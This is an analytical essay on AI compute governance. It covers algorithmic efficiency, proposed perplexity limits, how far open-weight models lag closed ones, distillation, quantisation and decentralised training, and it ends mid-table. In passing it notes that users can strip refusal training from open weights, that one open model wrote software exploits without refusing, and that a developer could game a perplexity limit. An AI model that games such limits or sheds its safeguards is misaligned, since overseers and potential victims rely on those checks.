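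Scher, who led the writing of MIRI's draft treaty, distinguishes two rates that people often confuse. Frontier progress is how much further a leading developer could get with the same compute. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls, and it is usually quicker because followers know what is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs. The catch-up rate determines how long a fixed compute limit remains effective. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates this rate from models released between 2023 and 2025 as 16× or 60× per year, depending on how the results are averaged. Taking other evidence into account, Scher settled on about 20× per year.

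These numbers are shaky. The estimates for different levels of capability ranged from 2 to almost 30,000. The method also selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so a mistaken estimate of one model's compute can set the trend. A critic who replied to Scher added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models make up for some training with extra inference. But the two disagreed less than it seemed. When they predicted how far the compute needed for one score would fall over the following year, the critic said about thirteenfold and Scher said twentyfold.

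The Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10 for all stages of training, though its author acknowledges that his guess could easily change.

| Estimate | What it covers | g | Range | Delay before 16 H100s could match GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 4.5 years |
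| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI essay | All training | 10 | 2–50 | 1.9 years |
| Scher | Catch-up, including some later training | 20 | 2–200 | 1.5 years |

Within the essay's range alone, the delay could be anything from about one year to more than six. Scher's data allow a rough check for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index he used, and the compute needed to score at least 20 fell about 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, 16 H100s running for a year could have produced a model with GPT-4's score by about spring 2025. Models with the same benchmark score aren't necessarily equally useful, but this limit has probably already been overtaken.

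*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University, measures the size of models instead of their training compute. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well, divided by the number the model has. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the researchers found that density in 29 open base models doubled about every 3.3 months, which is a twelvefold increase each year. The training compute needed for a given capability doesn't fall that fast, because developers often make a small model strong by training it on much more text.

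The trend also doesn't hold for everything a model can do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a test of factual recall on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year, but the researchers found no significant improvement. Small models have become better at reasoning, but apparently not at storing facts. A dangerous capability that depends on obscure knowledge may therefore take longer to reach small models, unless they can look the knowledge up.

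### Where the gains come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If g were 10 throughout, the later methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The Epoch AI essay suggests two explanations: better data, and inventions that help more at larger scale.

There is fairly direct evidence that better data reduces the compute needed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed twelvefold, and better model designs and training recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which a single A100 could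 perform in a day. The results also exclude training after pretraining, and Patel and Han think that careful selection of data may matter less for large models.

Some of the best new data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Because followers learn partly from stronger models, the measured catch-up rate is an uncertain guide to what would happen under a worldwide limit. If nobody trained stronger models, followers could still learn from the strong models that already exist, but not from better ones.

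Distillation also matters for the exemption in California's SB 27. Lifland and colleagues worry that a new model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP could beat larger ones that are only several months old. That looks doubtful at the measured rates. A model trained on 10^25 FLOP would have to come about 1.7 years after one trained on 5 × 10^26 to match it if g is 10, and more than a year after if g is 20. But the worry is still reasonable, because a company with a large model might close the gap much sooner by training a small one on the large one's outputs.

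The other explanation is that some inventions improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that is twice as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP but a thousand times as efficient at 10^25. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach of MIT. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. The team estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more text.

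If this is right, a method that greatly improves efficiency in a large cluster can bring only a modest improvement in a small one. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, while hardware improved by a factor of 32 over the same period. But 16 H100s can perform about 25 million times that much computation in a year, and at about 10^23 FLOP the study still implies a g of around 2.2. At that rate, the 16 H100s would match GPT-4 after five and a half years, so scale dependence lengthens the delay but doesn't prevent small clusters from catching up.

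The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so its figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The researchers also concluded that progress comes in occasional jumps separated by long periods of refinement. That would make it hard to lower a legal compute limit on a schedule, because a single invention could bring as much progress at once as the schedule had allowed for over several years.

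### Do small developers catch up?

Even if small developers can eventually match what large ones do today, the large ones will have more capable models by then. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this lead will matter less and less. They call models trained on a small, fixed budget "meek".

They start from a scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

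loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, meaning FLOP adjusted for better methods. The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the error above that floor, so a leader needs more and more compute for each further gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Each year hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computing for their money, and better methods make it 2.8 times as effective. One developer's budget never changes, while the other's grows about 3.6-fold a year. After t years, the small developer's loss exceeds the leader's by

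1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

| Years after both start with $1,000 | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The leaders' advantage is largest after a little over three years, then shrinks even as the difference in spending becomes very large. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leaders are well ahead a "governance window", because regulators can then concentrate on a few companies. After that, they think, restricting compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from spreading everywhere.

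The mathematics is sound, but a small gap in loss may mean a large gap in ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own test, the loss of its models fell by only 0.23, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI measures loss on different text, so the two scales aren't strictly comparable, but it would be rash to treat a gap of 0.09 as negligible.

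The argument also assumes that all models are learning to predict the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills that are not in the text, or to direct competition, where a slight advantage may be enough to win. On one benchmark in their data, cheap models had come closer to the best ones, but when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing.

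A year later, the same group qualified its conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On measures without a ceiling, the gap usually persists unless performance rises extremely slowly with compute. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, she will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so she will keep benefiting from larger models.

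Dangerous capabilities also differ in whether they have a ceiling. Helping an amateur make a known pathogen has something close to one, since the instructions either work or they don't, and small developers' models will eventually reach it. Breaking into computers defended by AI has no obvious ceiling, so a larger cluster may remain an advantage indefinitely.

### Efficiency helps the leaders too

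*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs don't by themselves put small developers level with large ones. It describes two effects of efficiency, which it defines to include both cheaper hardware and better methods. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model than before. Large developers benefit from this too, so they usually discover new capabilities first.

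The formula can express a leader's advantage in years. Meta's Prometheus has about 47,500 times the computing power of 16 H100s. If both trained for equally long with the same methods, the smaller site would be nearly ten years behind when g is 3, but less than five when g is 10. Faster progress shortens the lead without changing the ratio of computing power. The actual lead over many competitors is shorter because they have their own clusters and can learn from the leader's models.

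Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders can do better than this calculation suggests, because they increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. But a leader that publishes its weights gives away the result of its compute advantage at once.

They conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided those risks come from the most capable models. Like Sastry and colleagues, they would use that time to build defences, but they warn that defences may be difficult to build in biotechnology.

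Efficiency therefore doesn't make large clusters unimportant, but the access effect still undermines any fixed limit, whatever the leaders do.

### Limiting prediction error instead of compute

A limit on the results of training wouldn't have to be lowered each time methods improved. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that Gundlach and colleagues use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, however developers achieve it.

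He expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour better. According to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, they might, for example, have to find a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

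OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that methods are now improving seven times as fast. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits the public record, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman's remark that one model represented two years of research. If gw is right, the rate should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

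Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP for a regulator worried about efficiency, because a developer who pretrains the same model with a tenth of the compute can get under a FLOP limit without changing the model's perplexity. But perplexity doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

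GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a general index of capability (the Rupture Brief and Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

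Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress such a limit would miss. He computed the base-model perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from that perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

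If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because the companies in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining, so they had less reason to concentrate on the later stages than they would under a limit. Ivanov thinks it far from certain that the result carries over. Halving the speed would still have a larger effect than most of the voluntary measures companies have announced.

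Comparing companies is a more practical problem, because each one measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any common limit. Both problems seem fixable. Ivanov adjusted for the difference in tokens in his study, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

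Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate training choices. Larsen and colleagues also expect better pretraining methods to accumulate unused, as they would under a rule that only delayed large training runs. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could strengthen, though they prefer limits on research compute.

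A perplexity limit and a compute limit would work better together than either alone. The perplexity limit covers more efficient pretraining, and the compute limit, if it counts every stage of training, restricts how much reinforcement learning a company can do. Neither covers more efficient reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit also works only on companies that let somebody test their models, so it could slow the leading laboratories but would not affect an unmonitored site with 16 H100s.

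## How capability reaches people without large clusters

Most people who run a capable model on modest hardware start from one that someone else trained on a large cluster. Training may take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, but copying the finished parameters takes only an internet connection and some disk space. Better methods also make training cheaper, but the argument that smaller models will spread anyway relies at least as much on how easily trained models can be copied.

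### From one training run to many users

The simplest route is to download a trained model's weights. Some developers publish them, and occasionally somebody leaks them. Anyone with the file and enough memory to hold it can run the model and change it.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small set of examples to teach it a skill or a manner of answering. Adjusting every parameter takes several times as much memory as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original parameters and training a small correction to each table of numbers in the model. If a table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA replaces it with

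W + B × A

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. People can share the correction as a small separate file, and others can add to it.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on answers from its own R1. In scores that Epoch AI collected, the resulting model got 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5-32B got 47%.

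A company can also distil a competitor's closed model by buying access to it. In June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven.

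Compression, or quantisation, stores each parameter in fewer bits. LLaMA-65B fills 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only about 33 at 4 bits. This makes the model slightly less accurate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss at one to three points on an index where the best laptop models score 47. Engineers can compress further by using about 2 bits for most parameters and 8 for the most sensitive ones.

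A model that fits in memory may still be too slow, because the computer has to read the parameters again for every token:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ data read per token

To generate each token with a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, a computer has to read about 40 gigabytes from memory. A laptop that reads 546 gigabytes per second therefore can't produce more than 14 tokens per second, and in practice it produces 8 to 12. Mixture-of-experts models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and the same laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second.

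### The LLaMA leak and the "no moat" memo

All four routes came together in the spring of 2023. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted them on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Hobbyists and universities soon built on them:

- **13 March:** Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. The programmer Eric Wang showed that LoRA could do this fine-tuning within hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU.
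- **18 March:** Georgi Gerganov ran LLaMA at a usable speed on a MacBook without a GPU by compressing it to 4 bits.
- **19 March:** A group from several universities released Vicuna, which they had fine-tuned for about $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.
- **3 April:** Berkeley researchers released Koala, which cost about $100 to fine-tune. More than half the time, people who compared its answers with ChatGPT's preferred Koala's or had no preference.

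This timeline comes from a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, wrote and circulated inside the company in early April, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it.

Sernau thought Google had no moat, or lasting advantage over competitors. He argued that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good. He also thought small models would improve faster than giant ones, because each cheap fine-tune could build on the last, whereas a company that retrained from scratch threw those improvements away. He called companies' tight control over how people used their models "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could choose a free model instead.

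The evidence that cheap models had nearly caught up was weak. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published that May by Berkeley researchers including several who had built Koala, tested the claim by fine-tuning small models on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters liked the results, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered closely. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Using a stronger base model helped much more than adding examples.

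That conclusion has held up better than the memo. Sernau was right that cheap adaptation would put useful models in many hands and that companies couldn't control models once they were out. But he expected small models to beat giant ones, and the open-weight models that later came close to the frontier were very large too. Kimi K3 has 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA. Distillation also works better than it did in 2023, as DeepSeek's science scores show, probably because the student models are stronger and the teacher models' outputs now include their reasoning.

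### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent measurement of the open-weight lag is from 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale.

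The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Other flagship open-weight models were also roughly two to six months behind at launch: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, by 175.

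Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models on its own index since January 2026. The difference in score is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models.

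Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla calculates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so at any one time they can complete tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)) as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

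For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

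### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, as the results for one model, GLM-5.2, show. Three groups have compared it with earlier closed models since its release in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI tested the model in its hacking study, and yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

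| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, UK test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, US test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, US test | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, UK test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

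The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ even more. It was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about eight months behind on CAISI's overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Some benchmarks are now too easy to show differences between the models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 41.7% and 78.0% on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI has never published PortBench, so no developer can have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai had reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

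Long tasks also tend to favour closed models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes results on AISI's network attacks as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but independent work suggests the same. *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that write fast code for GPUs, found that open-weight models rarely modelled a program's performance methodically and often ignored performance errors instead of diagnosing them.

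The gap isn't always larger in real use, though. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for staff who run the CMS particle-physics experiment at CERN. The best open-weight model there matched GPT-5.3, then about four months old, and a human panel found its answers mostly correct and useful.

These studies can't include models that companies have not released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than the figures suggest. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and an attacker might.

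Most of the evidence fits a lag of three to six months for general ability, but for long or dangerous tasks, six or seven months seems a better guess than three.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They count three such eras, for early scaling, reasoning and agents. They find that open-weight developers took half as long to catch up each time, though three eras are too few to establish a trend.

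A simple extrapolation of the lag has already failed. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026, while warning that this was one benchmark of 18. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### What the leading open-weight models need

Open-weight models can be large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot has compressed the parameters to little more than 4 bits each. Just holding it in memory takes twenty 80-gigabyte A100s, and Yotta Labs (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

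| Open-weight model | Parameters | Used on each token | Memory | 80 GB A100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed | 284 billion | 13 billion | 81 GB | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 63 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, compressed | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 1 |

Kimi K3 wouldn't fit within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that MIRI's draft treaty allows at an unmonitored site. But if somebody compressed it as tightly as the version of DeepSeek V4 Flash in the table, it would take up about 800 gigabytes and fit, though it would lose some quality.

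Few individuals own 64 AI chips, but many could rent them for a while. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour, though newer chips cost more. Most users don't need to rent chips, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by the token. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights. AISI estimated that one long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

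A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who rents chips and loads the weights themselves avoids that check. The cloud company would see a small customer using a few dozen chips, which is not unusual.

Training is another matter. Outsiders can only estimate what Kimi K3 took, because the amount of text isn't known. By the usual rule of thumb, the model needs 6 × 104 billion FLOP for each training token. If it learned from between 14.8 trillion tokens, the figure for DeepSeek-V3, and 40 trillion, the total was

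6 × 104 × 10^9 × (14.8 to 40) × 10^12 ≈ 0.9 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

One model that anyone may download, and that a few dozen chips can run, would have needed about 10,000 to 26,000 A100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, before any reinforcement learning. The upper end is slightly more than GPT-4 took. The model was therefore probably first trained on a cluster of the size that people wanted to control in 2023.

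### How long the frontier takes to reach one consumer GPU

The most direct measurement is from August 2025, when Epoch AI compared models small enough to run on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. On four benchmarks and rankings, the small models matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI added that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Several models in its data were made by distillation, including DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B.

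Evidence since then is less direct. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. The score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. A model that scores 47 isn't 4.7 times as intelligent as one that scores 10, so the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months goes further than the index supports. But the improvement is large, and it came almost entirely from better models. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only 15 gigabytes when compressed, so it also fits on a gaming GPU.

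Mozilla's figures from September 2026 separate the effects of openness and size. On a later version of the same index, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model. The best that would run on one server scored ten points below it, and the best on a single GPU scored 23 points below. The laptop score rose two points a month between October 2025 and May 2026. At that pace, single-GPU models would gain 23 points in about a year, although the comparison is rough because the index version changed.

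Other estimates of the lag between leading models and those that run on a single GPU range more widely, from about five months to nearly two years. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, runs on one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that it matches Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about five months older, on selected benchmarks. Alibaba ran those tests itself, so five months is probably too optimistic. Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* forecast in mid-2026 that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already about half a year behind the leading models, so the total lag would be nearly two years.

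A reasonable central guess is that models running on consumer hardware lag the most capable models by a year. The lag is longer for work that takes many hours or depends on obscure facts, which small models still store poorly. Someone who can rent chips can largely ignore this lag. It matters most for governments that hope to find misuse in cloud records, because nobody else has a record of what a person runs at home.

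### Would models spread regardless?

Opponents of controls argue that capable models will spread regardless of what governments do about large clusters, and this is true of models with public weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, block accounts or repair a safeguard. Users can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They may not need to, since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop a software exploit.

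Public models can also improve after their release. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to training after pretraining, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Another developer with enough chips could improve any published base model the same way, so a ban on new pretraining runs would not stop open-weight models from improving.

The argument that capability will spread regardless of controls on large clusters is wrong for models that nobody has trained yet. Fine-tuning, distillation and compression all require a model that has already been trained. If governments stopped the largest training runs everywhere, open-weight developers would eventually have no one ahead of them to follow and would depend on better methods and their own clusters.

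Limiting the chips that open-weight developers can use would also slow those developers. Suppose a company could use only 2,400 A100s, the amount above which the November export rule restricts computing for Chinese customers. In 90 days it could perform between an eleventh and a quarter of the operations that training Kimi K3 seems to have taken. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, better methods would make up the difference in seven to twelve months. The company could also run its chips for longer than 90 days, so the delay might be shorter.

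Controls on training would have to reach almost every capable developer, because anyone can use a model once its weights are published. Companies that have released open weights include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Amazon and OpenAI in the United States. American export controls can slow the Chinese companies but don't stop American ones from publishing. Requiring safety tests before anyone releases the weights of a highly capable model would address publication more directly than limiting training, though the rule couldn't bind companies abroad.

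Developers of closed models also affect how capability spreads, through what they allow others to copy. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. Its general lag at release was only about three months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if closed models refused most requests for help with attacks, leaving little to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models delay the spread of dangerous skills to open models.

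### What a delay is worth

Supporters of controls can accept that a capability will eventually spread and still want to delay it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. On this view, a control that adds six months to the lag is useful even if it doesn't prevent the spread, because the fixes made in that time last.

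Sernau drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if free models make control ineffective, restrictions mainly burden the people who obey them, and a company does better to publish its own models and benefit from what others build. The July open-weights letter argued that defenders also need good models, so a delay can hurt them too. For example, a small hospital that can't send its data to a closed provider has to wait for an open-weight model, just as an attacker does.

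How much a delay helps depends on who has the better models in the meantime and how fast those people work. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its results when open-weight models would match them. If the usual lag of four to seven months applied, the time to prepare ran out between August and November.

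Some defenders will have used that time badly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's source code but had not yet delivered them to users. They had found the flaws first but lost that advantage because an open-weight model could identify the flaws from the published fixes. A browser maker could prevent this by delivering each fix to users as soon as it becomes public, and could probably arrange that within a few months.

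Defences against biological weapons take much longer to develop, as Amodei argued in his reply to the open-weights letter. Even if limits on chips added a year to an open-weight lag of half a year, that would be too little time to build defences from nothing, though it could be enough to finish work on vaccines and detection that was already well under way.

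## Whether training can do without one large cluster

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 still depends on the large cluster that trained it. If people could train such models on chips scattered across many places, governments would lose much of their control over training too. "Decentralised training" usually means training one model on chips in several places, which covers two quite different activities. A company may link its own giant data centres, or many people may pool small numbers of chips over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term only for the second, because policy discussions often confuse the two. Both must handle the large amount of data that chips exchange during training.

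### What slow links do to a training run

In ordinary training, every copy of the model shares its proposed changes with the others after each step. The standard way of adding them up sends about twice the size of the full set of changes over each copy's connection. For LLaMA-65B, with two bytes per number, that is

2 × 65 billion × 2 bytes = 260 gigabytes

| Connection | Speed | Time to send 260 gigabytes |
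|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip link inside an A100 server | 600 gigabytes per second | Under 1 second |
| One network link in a data centre | 400 gigabits per second | 5 seconds |
| Fast business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 3.5 minutes |
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | 9.6 hours |

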